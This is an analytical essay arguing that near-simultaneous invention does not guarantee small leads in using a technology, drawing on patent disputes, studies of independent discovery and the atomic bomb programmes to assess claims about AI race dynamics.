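# Why Near-Simultaneous Invention Does Not Guarantee a Small Technological Lead

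## The argument from simultaneous invention to small leads

Simultaneous invention occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time. Sociologists have gathered cases since the early twentieth century, and some people now apply this pattern to artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that if good ideas come to several inventors at once, nobody can get far ahead in a technology, so the developers of advanced AI will stay too close together for any one of them to dominate the rest.

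The sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term *multiple* for a discovery or invention that two or more people or groups make independently. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of making aluminium, which uses an electric current to extract the metal from aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Neither knew of the other's work, as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil recount in *The future of AI is already written* (2025).

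Multiples can also be made years apart, so a list of them doesn't show that the discoverers were tied. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, left many discoveries that remained unknown after his death and that others then made again, a case that *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes from Merton.

### From the idea to its use

An invention goes through several stages before anyone gains much from it. At *conception*, someone has a definite idea of the invention and how it would work. *Development* turns this idea into a first working version. *Scaling up* turns the working version into output of useful size, cost and reliability. For a metal, this means going from a few grams in a laboratory to a smelter that sells it by the tonne. *Deployment* means putting the technology to use across an economy, an army or an organisation.

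To profit from an invention, its owner also needs what economists call *complementary assets*, such as factories, suppliers, skilled staff, customers, energy or legal rights. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that works out how to exploit previously inaccessible ore in its own ground. Even if other companies are free to copy the technique, the first may still profit because it owns the ore. Bostrom uses the example to explain why firms sometimes invent things they cannot keep to themselves. It also shows that an idea and its benefits can be distributed differently, since everybody may have the technique while only some have ore.

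### What it means to be ahead

The *clock-time lead* is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The *capability lead* is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. When progress speeds up, a constant clock-time lead produces a growing capability lead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of two countries developing AI, illustrates how a delay of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, but takes about 15 of those months to reach 0.5. A rival on the same path three months behind would be at about 0.5 when the leader reached 1. At the start of the period, even a six-month delay amounts to a gap of only about 0.06. These figures describe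 a scenario and are not estimates of where any country stands.

The clock-time lead also depends on the follower. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and remain ahead. The catch-up time is the clock-time lead for a leader that stops. In the baseline, the follower is six months behind by the calendar but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Most of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less of that to absorb as the gap closes. A follower with the same calendar lag but as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

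An *exploitation lead* is how far one actor is ahead of the next in using a technology at effective scale, rather than in inventing it. This is the lead that matters to customers and generals, and its size does not follow from the definition of a multiple.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is far larger than an ordinary exploitation lead. Bostrom, who named it in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as technological and other advantages great enough to permit "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the term for a state, company or other actor that could take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. An actor can have this advantage without ever taking control because, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, it might be too cautious or too ethical to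 try, or might try and fail.

### The inference and its parts

With these terms the reasoning from simultaneous invention to AI looks like this:

1. Important inventions are usually multiples.
2. So whoever conceives an important invention first has rivals close behind at the start.
3. So leads in using the invention are small.
4. So no AI project will get far enough ahead of the others to dominate them.

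Different writers defend different parts of the argument. Merton made the strongest claim about how common multiples are, hypothesizing that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". Barnett and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. As an example, they infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that full automation of work is inevitable. But the first user of an inevitable invention could still be its only user for ten years, so their argument, even if sound, does not settle how large leads will be.

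People who expect leads in AI to be small mostly argue from the way technology spreads. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that advantages in AI erode much faster than talk of an arms race suggests, in part because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes and then disputes a view he had often heard, that progress will be continuous, many projects will share in it through trade and theft, and coalitions will offset the frontrunner's advantage.

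The AI researcher Paul Christiano quantified a similar idea in a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His argument compares one team with the whole world, so it could hold even if the team were decades ahead of the runner-up.

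Another argument for the same conclusion comes from history. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that the first movers in electricity, cars and computers made fortunes without changing the overall balance of power, and that all developed countries now have all three. The essay makes exceptions for nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, and for a sudden runaway in AI. The observation about electricity is fair, but it concerns where countries ended up and leaves open how long the later ones waited.

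None of these arguments needs simultaneous invention as a premise. If the inference from multiples fails, they may still succeed.

The last step of the inference is ambiguous, because a "small" lead can be small in time or in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, where level 30 might give its owner domination over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. On this picture, being close behind in time may not protect a follower unless it is also close in capability. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom accepted that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He still thought domination possible, because a project that starts its rapid growth just after the leader could be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner,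 whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" would be decisive in a rapid *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI and a lead in capability therefore speeds up its own growth. A short lead in time therefore rules out domination only if progress is slow enough to keep the capability lead small as well.

That difficulty arises only once the size of the lead is known. The first question is whether rivals who conceive an invention at about the same time are still close when they put it to use, and this should be tested stage by stage.

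### Adding up the stages

If each actor finishes one stage before starting the next, the exploitation lead is a sum:

exploitation lead = gap at conception + difference in development time + difference in scaling-up time + difference in deployment time

The durations in this table are hypothetical and are given in years. Each difference is the follower's time minus the leader's, so it is negative where the follower is quicker.

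| Stage | Leader takes | Follower takes | Difference | Follower's total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Development | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Scaling up | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Deployment | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 |

The two inventors have the idea about ten weeks apart, which a historian would call nearly simultaneous, but the follower reaches effective use 3.2 years after the leader. If they had the idea at the same time, the delay would still be three years. If the follower needed two years less than the leader for scaling up, instead of two years more, it would reach effective use 0.8 years before the leader, despite having the idea later.

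In real projects, stages overlap, and a follower who copies a working design may skip much of development, which appears in the sum as a large negative difference. Still, the gap at conception is only one of four terms, and a small gap there helps predict the total only if the other terms are also small, or tend to be small when it is.

The same separation matters when rivals can already build equally capable technology. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* offers a framework for telling when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a durable one. The post introducing it, which has the same title, discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that in January 2025 appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The post argues that convergence in capabilities is not the same as convergence in economic outcomes.

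### Why many rivals might mean small gaps

Defenders of the inference have a good reply to the arithmetic. Frequent multiples are a sign that many people are capable of making any given invention. When many people are working on it, someone is likely to finish soon after the winner, even if how long each of them takes depends largely on luck.

Suppose *n* rivals have the idea on the same day, and the time each needs to complete the work follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*. This distribution describes a task with a constant chance of success per month, however long the worker has been at it. With *n* rivals trying, the first success comes *n* times as fast as it would for one of them alone, after *m/n* years on average. At that moment *n* − 1 rivals are left, and because past effort makes no difference to their chances, each is in the same position as on the first day. The next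 success therefore takes another *m/(n − 1)* years on average:

expected gap between first and second = *m/(n − 1)*

If each inventor takes six years on average, the expected gap between the first and second to finish is one year among seven rivals and six years between two. Many celebrated multiples, including Hall and Héroult's, are known as pairs. Under these assumptions, even if two inventors conceive the same thing at the same time, the expected gap between them is as long as the average time one inventor needs to finish. The expected gap is small only when there are many rivals, and even then it is an average. The gap, like the completion times, is exponentially distributed, so among seven rivals there is still about a one in seven chance that the winner has more than two years alone.

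The exponential model weakens the inference to a small lead by treating the whole project as a single random event. If the same six-year average is divided into four separate stages, each averaging a year and a half, the expected gap between two rivals drops from six years to about 3.3, because bad luck in one stage partly cancels good luck in another. Luck therefore matters less, relative to the project's length, in a long project with many independent steps than in a short one, provided that the rivals are equally good at every step.

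Three conditions hold the formula up: the rivals must all persist, they must have similar resources, and their durations must be independent.

Take resources first. Let one of two rivals be weak, with a mean of 20 years, while the other keeps its mean of six. The stronger finishes first with probability 10/13, and the weaker then needs another 20 years on average. With probability 3/13 the weaker gets there first and the stronger needs another six. The expected gap is

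(10/13 × 20) + (3/13 × 6) ≈ 16.8 years

instead of six. In a field of seven the damage is slight: six rivals with a mean of six years and one with a mean of 20 have an expected gap of about 1.1 years. With one strong rival and six weak ones it is about 2.7 years. Counting heads is therefore misleading, and the number to put into the formula is the number of rivals who are about as strong as the leader. Gan's model points the same way, since the follower there takes 12 months to catch a halted leader with its own resources and 4.4 with the leader's.

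It is also doubtful that rivals will persist, because competitors who see that they have lost a race often give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies how AI firms might agree to slow down, cites work by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Harris and Vickers on research races in which firms watch one another and those that fall behind become discouraged. If five of the six remaining rivals give up when the first one finishes, the expected gap goes from one year back to six. If all six give up, no one else finishes. Secrecy can prevent this discouragement, because a firm will not give up over progress it cannot see. But secrecy also hurts the follower. In the paper's model, a longer delay before a firm's internal capabilities become visible lets that firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

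If finishing times are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the gap. It overestimates the gap when everyone is waiting for the same faster chip, because they will tend to finish together. But if the leader buys most of those chips, it finishes sooner and everyone else finishes later, so the formula underestimates the gap. Copying also makes finishing times dependent, since the winner's success shortens the work left for the others.

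The possibility that rivals share the same circumstances is also the best argument for the inference as a whole. Inventors presumably reach the same idea at nearly the same time because they read the same papers, own similar instruments and respond to the same demand. These shared circumstances may well also lead them to develop the idea at a similar pace, and perhaps let them buy from the same suppliers afterwards. A small gap at conception would then be evidence of small differences later, and the four terms of the sum would tend to be small together.

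Bostrom's paper on openness gives this some support in the case of AI. He argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be able to field systems close to the best. He adds that one company or small group seems more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough on its own than to gain a similarly large advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power, which is fairly widely spread and can be bought. On this view, the later stages could be more even than the first. But he also notes that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even when the idea is public and has no legal protection. And if a rival cannot buy the computing power, because it lacks the money or because nobody will sell, sharing algorithms does not reduce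 the difference in computing power.

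## What records of simultaneous invention measure

Multiples bear directly on only one of the four terms in the sum, the gap at conception, and even that gap is not recorded. An idea leaves no trace until somebody writes it down, files it, builds it or publishes it, which may happen long after they think of it. Each kind of record dates one of these later events.

### What the dates refer to

Lists of multiple discoveries, such as the one of some 150 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922 and Robert Merton's later collection, mostly date discoveries by publication or announcement. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gives reasons to be wary of such dates. Scientists who fear a rival may keep their early work secret and then publish prematurely to secure a claim. Those without rivals can take their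 time, as Sigmund Freud did during a period when, he recalled, his publications "could always lag far behind my knowledge" because nobody threatened his priority.

Merton's notes on Freud include a case in which the order of the discoverers depends on which event one dates. Josef Breuer, Freud's older colleague, treated his first case of hysteria by their method in about 1881. The French psychologist Pierre Janet published related findings in a book in 1889. Freud then pressed Breuer to publish, because Janet had anticipated some of his results, and their joint book appeared in 1895. Breuer's treatment came some eight years before Janet's book, but his own book came six years after it. The case also suggests that when news of a rival prompts someone to publish, the two publications can be closer in time than the ideas were.

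Records of American patent disputes come closer to dating the idea itself. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while other countries gave it to the first to file. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an *interference* to establish who had invented it first. Patents now go to the first inventor to file, as *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) explains, so the office no longer has to establish who invented first for new applications.

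A patent interference, a dispute over who invented something first, involves both filing dates and invention dates. According to *An Empirical Investigation of Patent Races*, a preliminary study by Cohen and Ishii (2005), the side with the earlier filing date is presumed to have invented first, and the other side has to prove an earlier invention. The filing date may come from an older application, such as a foreign one, that already contained the key part. Among the interferences in the study's sample, which the patent office declared between 1988 and 1994, its board decided only 23%, and the parties settled the rest. In most cases, then, an outsider can learn when each side filed but gets no official answer about when either side had the idea.

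Two filings on the same day can record different events. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone on one day in 1876. According to the patent scholar Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Gray filed a caveat, which entitled an inventor still working on a device to be notified of competing applications. Bell filed a full application, but he didn't get his device to work until March. Bell's filing date therefore records when he submitted a description of a telephone, not when he had a working one.

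*How common is independent discovery?*, a survey from Clancy's newsletter on innovation research, describes several other ways that researchers look for multiples in modern scientific papers. Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that readers take them for the same finding. Painter and colleagues searched for new technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year. Usually, several authors had borrowed the same concept from another field.

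Hill and Stein used the archive where structural biologists deposit their models of proteins, usually in confidence, before publishing. Each deposit gives a date for finished work, so this archive comes closer than the other records to showing two teams completing the same project. However, the finished work is a model of a molecule, which does not have to be manufactured.

### How far apart the discoverers are

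Multiples need not be close in time, as the case of Cavendish showed, and Lemley's historical examples give an idea of the range.

| Invention | Who | What the dates refer to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell and Gray | Papers filed at the patent office | Same day |
| Human genome sequence | A public project and the company Celera | Publication | Within two months |
| Integrated circuit | Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce | Invention | A few months |
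| Electrical battery | Von Kleist and Cuneus | Invention | About a year |
| Sewing machine | Walter Hunt and Elias Howe | Invention | Ten years |
| Telephone transmitter | Philip Reis and Bell | Reis's device and Bell's patent | About 16 years |

The pairs at the top of the table are not all independent. Lemley says the two genome projects knew about each other, so they were in an open race. At the bottom of the table, Reis in 1860 and Bell in 1876 may not have invented the same thing. If they did, Bell was 16 years behind at the first stage, before anyone had built a telephone network. Lemley's longest interval is for movable type, since printers in Asia had worked out the basic idea centuries before Gutenberg.

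Gaps of decades also occur where politics has kept scientists apart. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy summarizes, compared the titles of scientific papers on the two sides and found that they grew less similar each year until the war ended. If discoveries were inevitable at a certain time, the separated groups should have kept making the same ones.

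The Cold War lasted longer, and Borjas and Doran found whole areas of mathematics that Soviet researchers had developed and Americans had hardly touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he could finally ask a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy is cautious about the size of the effect, because opening the border did not obviously change the amount or quality of American mathematics. But these episodes suggest that near-simultaneous invention becomes less common when people stop reading the same papers.

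### How common multiples are

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody listed the discoveries that only one person made. Merton also noted that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. The lists don't supply that number, which is the *n* in the formula for the expected gap between the first and second inventors.

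The studies in Clancy's survey allow an estimate of frequency because they can be set against a larger body of research or patents.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 academics in mathematics and the sciences, 1966 | Someone else has already published the respondent's current project | 1.2% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams independently work out closely related structures | 2.9% |
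| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 lasting new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduces the term in the same year | 5.6% (197 terms) |
| Bikard | 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a biomedical database | Later papers repeatedly cite two papers side by side | Under 0.04% (10,927 pairs) |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million patent applications that succeeded | The patent office issues a decision in an interference | 0.02% (1,329 decisions) |

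The top three rates are closer than they look. Hagstrom's respondents were presumably halfway through their projects on average, so Clancy doubles their rate to about 2.5% for a whole project. He lowers the rate for new terms to 2 or 3%, because one author may have published two papers with the same term in a year. Bikard's rate is too low because his method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and enough of the papers citing them are available in full. Clancy could not tell how many of the 29.3 million qualify.

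Rates of patent interference vary widely between fields. Cohen and Ishii estimate that 5% of biotechnology applications in the period they studied led to an interference. The rate for drugs was more than three times the average for all technologies, while the rate for computers and electrical inventions was about half the average. They argue that firms race hardest where patents protect best, as they do for chemical formulae. If so, the frequency of simultaneous invention reflects how many people are competing for the reward as well as how feasible the invention has become.

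Clancy suggests that famous discoveries are so often multiples probably because valuable ideas attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that more than one team solved also received more citations over five years, 26 against 17 for the others. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards don't attract as many people, and Clancy thinks it may be a very long time before anyone else discovers them.

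If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays constant at 2 to 3% a year, the probability that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67%, and the chance of a second discovery takes 23 to 34 years to reach one half. For an important idea, Clancy supposes, for illustration, a rate of 10% a year. The probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years then falls to 12%, and the chance of a second discovery reaches one half in a little under seven years. That is a good deal of duplication by the standards of the history of science, but seven years would be a long time for a competitor to have an idea to itself, provided that it could keep the idea secret.

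A technology usually needs more than one idea, so it takes longer for others to discover everything it requires. Suppose it needs three ideas, each with a 10% chance per year of a second discoverer, independent of the others. The average wait until all three have one is about 18 years, compared with ten for a single idea, and the second discoverers may be three different people who don't know each other. In his account of genius, Merton similarly held that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. An inventor may therefore be the only person with all the ideas, even if someone else has independently discovered each one. Copying would shorten the wait, but the follower would then no longer be an independent discoverer.

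### Lemley and his critics

Lemley makes the strongest modern case that two or more teams, working independently, invent almost every significant new technology at about the same time. His many examples include the steam engine, the telegraph, the light bulb, the aeroplane and the computer. He attributes the pattern to shared knowledge and demand, and also to sudden changes in what is cheap or available. If batteries abruptly become cheaper and last longer, many people will think of making old devices portable. Invention also proceeds in steps, so everyone who knows the twelfth step can take the thirteenth.

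He allows some exceptions, most of them accidents, such as the mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin. The photocopier is his one clear example of a deliberate invention with no near-simultaneous rival.

He also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits target independent inventors rather than copiers. This is good evidence that independent invention continues today, at least among defendants in patent lawsuits. But the figure doesn't measure the time between inventions, since a defendant may have reached the invention independently years after the patent holder.

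John Howells and Ron Katznelson object that Lemley treats different inventions and successive improvements as a single invention. In a reply on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, they also complain that he relies on histories of scientific discoveries, including oxygen and the theory of evolution, which are not inventions. They point out that a court upheld James Watt's steam engine patent despite the earlier patents his opponents produced, which in their view proves that Watt had invented something different. In an extract on IPWatchdog, they make the same argument about Edison. They say that the earlier lamps of William Sawyer and Albon Man lasted a few hours, that Edison's lasted a hundred times longer, and that no one else made an equivalent lamp at the time.

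In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley says that his critics examined only four of his 33 inventions, omitting the telegraph, the telephone and the computer. On the light bulb, he says, they ignored the competing lamp of the English inventor Joseph Swan. He describes his claim as saying that the most significant inventions were often cases of "sequential improvement or simultaneous invention". Howells and Katznelson reply that the word "sequential" appears nowhere in his article and that he has changed his position. The charge that he changed his position is unfair, because the article does say that major inventions come from simultaneous invention, from incremental development by several people, or from both. But their objection has some merit, because a claim that covers both possibilities is much easier to support than the claim that nearly everything has simultaneous inventors, and an improvement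 that comes five years after the original is no evidence of a close race.

Neither side persuaded the other, though IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) reports that a later law review article by Lea Shaver sided with Lemley. Much of the dispute depends on how broadly one describes an invention. Many people invented an electric lamp with a glowing filament, but far fewer, and perhaps only one, invented a lamp that burned long enough to be worth buying. The broad description may be better for the history of ideas, but the narrower one matters for the size of a lead, because a rival whose lamp fails after a few hours has the same idea and hardly any of the market.

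Howells and Katznelson argue less convincingly when they treat the rarity of interferences as definitive proof that simultaneous invention is rare. Cohen and Ishii compare an interference to a photo finish. A race with a clear winner should not produce one, so the cases on file are only a small fraction of all simultaneous inventions. An engineer who finds a rival's patent and drops the project won't appear in the data either. The low count is therefore compatible with frequent independent invention, if the runner-up is usually late enough to give up.

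### Inventing and selling in Lemley's own cases

Lemley may be right about how common simultaneous invention is, but he gives no support to the idea that the inventors profit equally. He writes that initial inventors, with or without rivals, are frequently "pretty bad at commercializing their own inventions", and in the abstract of the published version of *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* he extends this to most first inventors. Some lack the skills to build a manufacturing business, and others misjudge what they have invented. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to be used mainly for messages between ships. The Wright brothers kept steering by warping the wings after others had adopted better movable flaps, and used their patent against those rivals.

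These stories were selected, not surveyed, so they can't establish how often first inventors fail. They do show that the order in which people have an idea may differ from the order in which they profit from it. Edison came to the incandescent lamp after Sawyer and Man but ended up with 75% of the market. Lemley credits him with a better filament and, above all, better manufacturing.

The penalty for coming a close second also varies greatly. In structural biology, most scientists whose rivals publish first still publish their own work, and Hill and Stein found that it gets only about 20% fewer citations. The penalty grows with the gap between the two publications. These scientists lose some credit but can still build on their results. Bell's competitors, by contrast, faced a patent that covered any device for sending sounds using an electrical current that varied like the sound itself, and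 the Supreme Court upheld it.

This evidence suggests that when potential discoverers can read each other's work, an idea whose importance people can see in advance rarely stays with one party for as long as a decade or two. None of the records contains the date of a first factory or a first thousand customers. Gray filed on the same day as Bell, and Lemley thinks Gray's receiver worked better than Bell's, but Bell's company came to dominate the telephone industry.

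## Development and scaling up

By 1941, scientists in Germany, France, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had all realized that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormously powerful bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. Germany and Japan never tested one. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Toby Ord (2022) calls the episode something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the Second World War attempted to develop the bomb, with different results.

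### Six countries with one idea

A nuclear explosion depends on fission, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus and releases energy. It also depends on a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933, and Lev Landau thought of it independently in the Soviet Union a year later. Neither knew of a substance that would sustain one. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium in December 1938, and after the news spread, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week.

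In April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and their war office started a project. According to *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, a summary history, American physicists saw the military potential as clearly as German ones did, and Hitler seemed to have a significant head start.

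The table follows Ord's account. The dates in the second column refer to different kinds of event, as dates of conception usually do.

| Country | Early sign that its scientists saw the possibility | What it committed during the war | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Papers on the chain reaction, March and April 1939 | Little; Germany conquered it in 1940 | 1960 |
| Germany | Secret meeting, April 1939 | Moderate support from 1939, low priority from 1942 | None |
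| United States | Chain reaction foreseen early in 1939; letter to President Roosevelt, August 1939 | $15 million in the first three years, about $1.8 billion in the next three | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Official programme, 1939 | Cut back in 1941; about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | 1949 |
| Britain | Memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, 1940 | Moderate support from 1940, then scientists sent to join the American project | 1952 |
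| Japan | Official programme, 1941 | About 100 researchers | None |

France published first and Germany organised first. Neither was among the first three countries with a bomb.

### Why most of the programmes stalled

Money was the largest difference. By the end of August 1945 the American programme had cost $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of a year's national output, and at its peak it employed some 125,000 people. Roughly two-thirds of the money went on construction. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly separated the rare isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, took 60% of the budget, compared with 4% for the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs.

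Ord distinguishes *insight*, the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from *grind*, the steady progress that comes from money and ordinary labour. Several countries had much of the insight by 1940, but only one government paid for the grind. But insight was scarce too. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated after Hitler came to power, and some then worked for the Allies.

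Germany could probably have found the money, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. But nobody knew how much would be enough. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays and only those who bid enough get anything. A government that spent half of what a bomb required would lose all that money, so caution was reasonable as long as estimates of the cost differed widely.

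Even people who understand a new technology well can greatly underestimate the cost of scaling it up. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 3,600 tonnes of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used five or six times as much uranium and was about four times as powerful, so the committee had the physics roughly right. But the committee expected a plant for ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. It put the operating cost at $1.4 million per bomb, and the real figure was about 70 times higher.

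#### Early technical choices

Several programmes also made early mistakes that delayed them by years. A nuclear reactor, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for a bomb, needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Graphite works well, but British and German scientists both measured it wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. The Americans told the British about the error, but nobody told the Germans, who relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

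The arrangement of the uranium also mattered. Fermi and Szilard realised in July 1939 that a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator was inefficient, and within days Szilard found the best layout, a lattice of uranium spheres. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium. This put a reactor out of their reach until information from spies corrected the mistake in 1943. The Germans mostly used layers. They first tried a lattice in February 1945 and came close to a self-sustaining reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

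American scientists made a comparable mistake. For two years they considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. British colleagues told them about the problem and the solution. None of these errors was hard to correct. A second measurement would have corrected the graphite error, but teams rarely recheck an option they have ruled out.

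A rich programme can protect itself against such mistakes by pursuing several approaches at once. The United States worked on both a uranium and a plutonium bomb, and tried several methods of separating uranium in parallel. Suppose that four routes each have a 40% chance of working in time, and that the chances are independent. A country that can afford only one route has a 40% chance of success, while a country that can afford all four has a chance of 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Money therefore makes the choice of design less important, as well as speeding up the work on each design, and a poorer rival with equally good ideas depends more on luck.

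Even the American programme gave up on centrifuges for separating uranium, as did the British and Soviet programmes. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work by combining fairly minor changes based on existing techniques. These centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. In Ord's view, the wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

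#### Problems that come with quantity

Producing a material by the kilogram can raise problems that don't appear in tiny samples. In a reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove and tends to start the chain reaction too early. The simplest bomb design, which fires one piece of metal at another along a gun barrel, was too slow for this plutonium. The Los Alamos laboratory instead had to crush a ball of it inwards with precisely shaped explosives, a technique called *implosion* that was exceptionally difficult to develop.

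Ord suspects that if the Americans had foreseen this problem, they might have dropped plutonium. That would have been a mistake, because the plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium route and produced more bombs. Although the two kinds of bomb faced very different obstacles, they were ready for use within three days of each other.

#### Rivals who stopped

Germany led the United States at one stage of reactor development but then stopped trying very hard. In April 1942 German scientists built a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German programme, recognised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a full-scale effort, but the physicists had not asked. An accident then damaged the reactor, and the government lowered the project's priority.

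In the models of research races described earlier, followers give up when they see that they are behind. But the Germans cut their programme without knowing what the Americans were doing, and Ord thinks it very likely that they would have expanded it if they had known in 1942. The Soviet Union, which did find out, enlarged its programme in 1942 and again straight after Hiroshima, when everyone could see that a bomb was feasible. So although news of a rival's progress can discourage a company that wants a profit, it can lead a government that fears for its survival to expand its programme.

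The American programme could easily have stalled too. It spent three years under a slow committee whose head, Lyman Briggs, filed away the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. If so, the four-year American lead over the Soviet Union came partly from Oliphant's trip and partly from information shared by Britain, a rival in conceiving the bomb.

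### Skill that documents leave out

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Lacking it can delay a follower who has all the right documents. The Soviet Union may have obtained some 10,000 pages on American and British atomic bomb work, and estimates quoted by Ord suggest that this saved it one or two years. It still didn't test a bomb until four years after the first American test. Missing skill can't explain all of that delay, because the Soviet programme was also short of uranium. According to the programme's director, uranium captured in Germany brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

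Knowing how to make a bomb did not enable Britain to build one quickly. British scientists worked at Los Alamos from 1943 and took their experience home, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. When the scientists returned, Britain had no plants to produce the fissile material.

The clearest evidence that skill matters comes from the United States. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that after the war the armed forces had no teams able to assemble even the few bombs they owned. The documents still existed, but Los Alamos and the army had to train new people, so the United States spent part of its monopoly on the bomb relearning how to assemble one.

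### From one bomb to an arsenal

After the first test, the United States had a working bomb, but an air force needs many. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, puts the American stockpile at 6 weapons in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Ord writes that shortly after the war, officials expected to make 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year, but the stockpile grew by only five in 1946.

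One reason was that production was in trouble. In 1946 technical difficulties threatened to close at least part of the Hanford reactor complex, which made the plutonium, and General Leslie Groves was struggling to hold together what was left of the wartime project. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, a witness recalled that he "looked grim and gray". According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, production of the first mass-produced American bomb began in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

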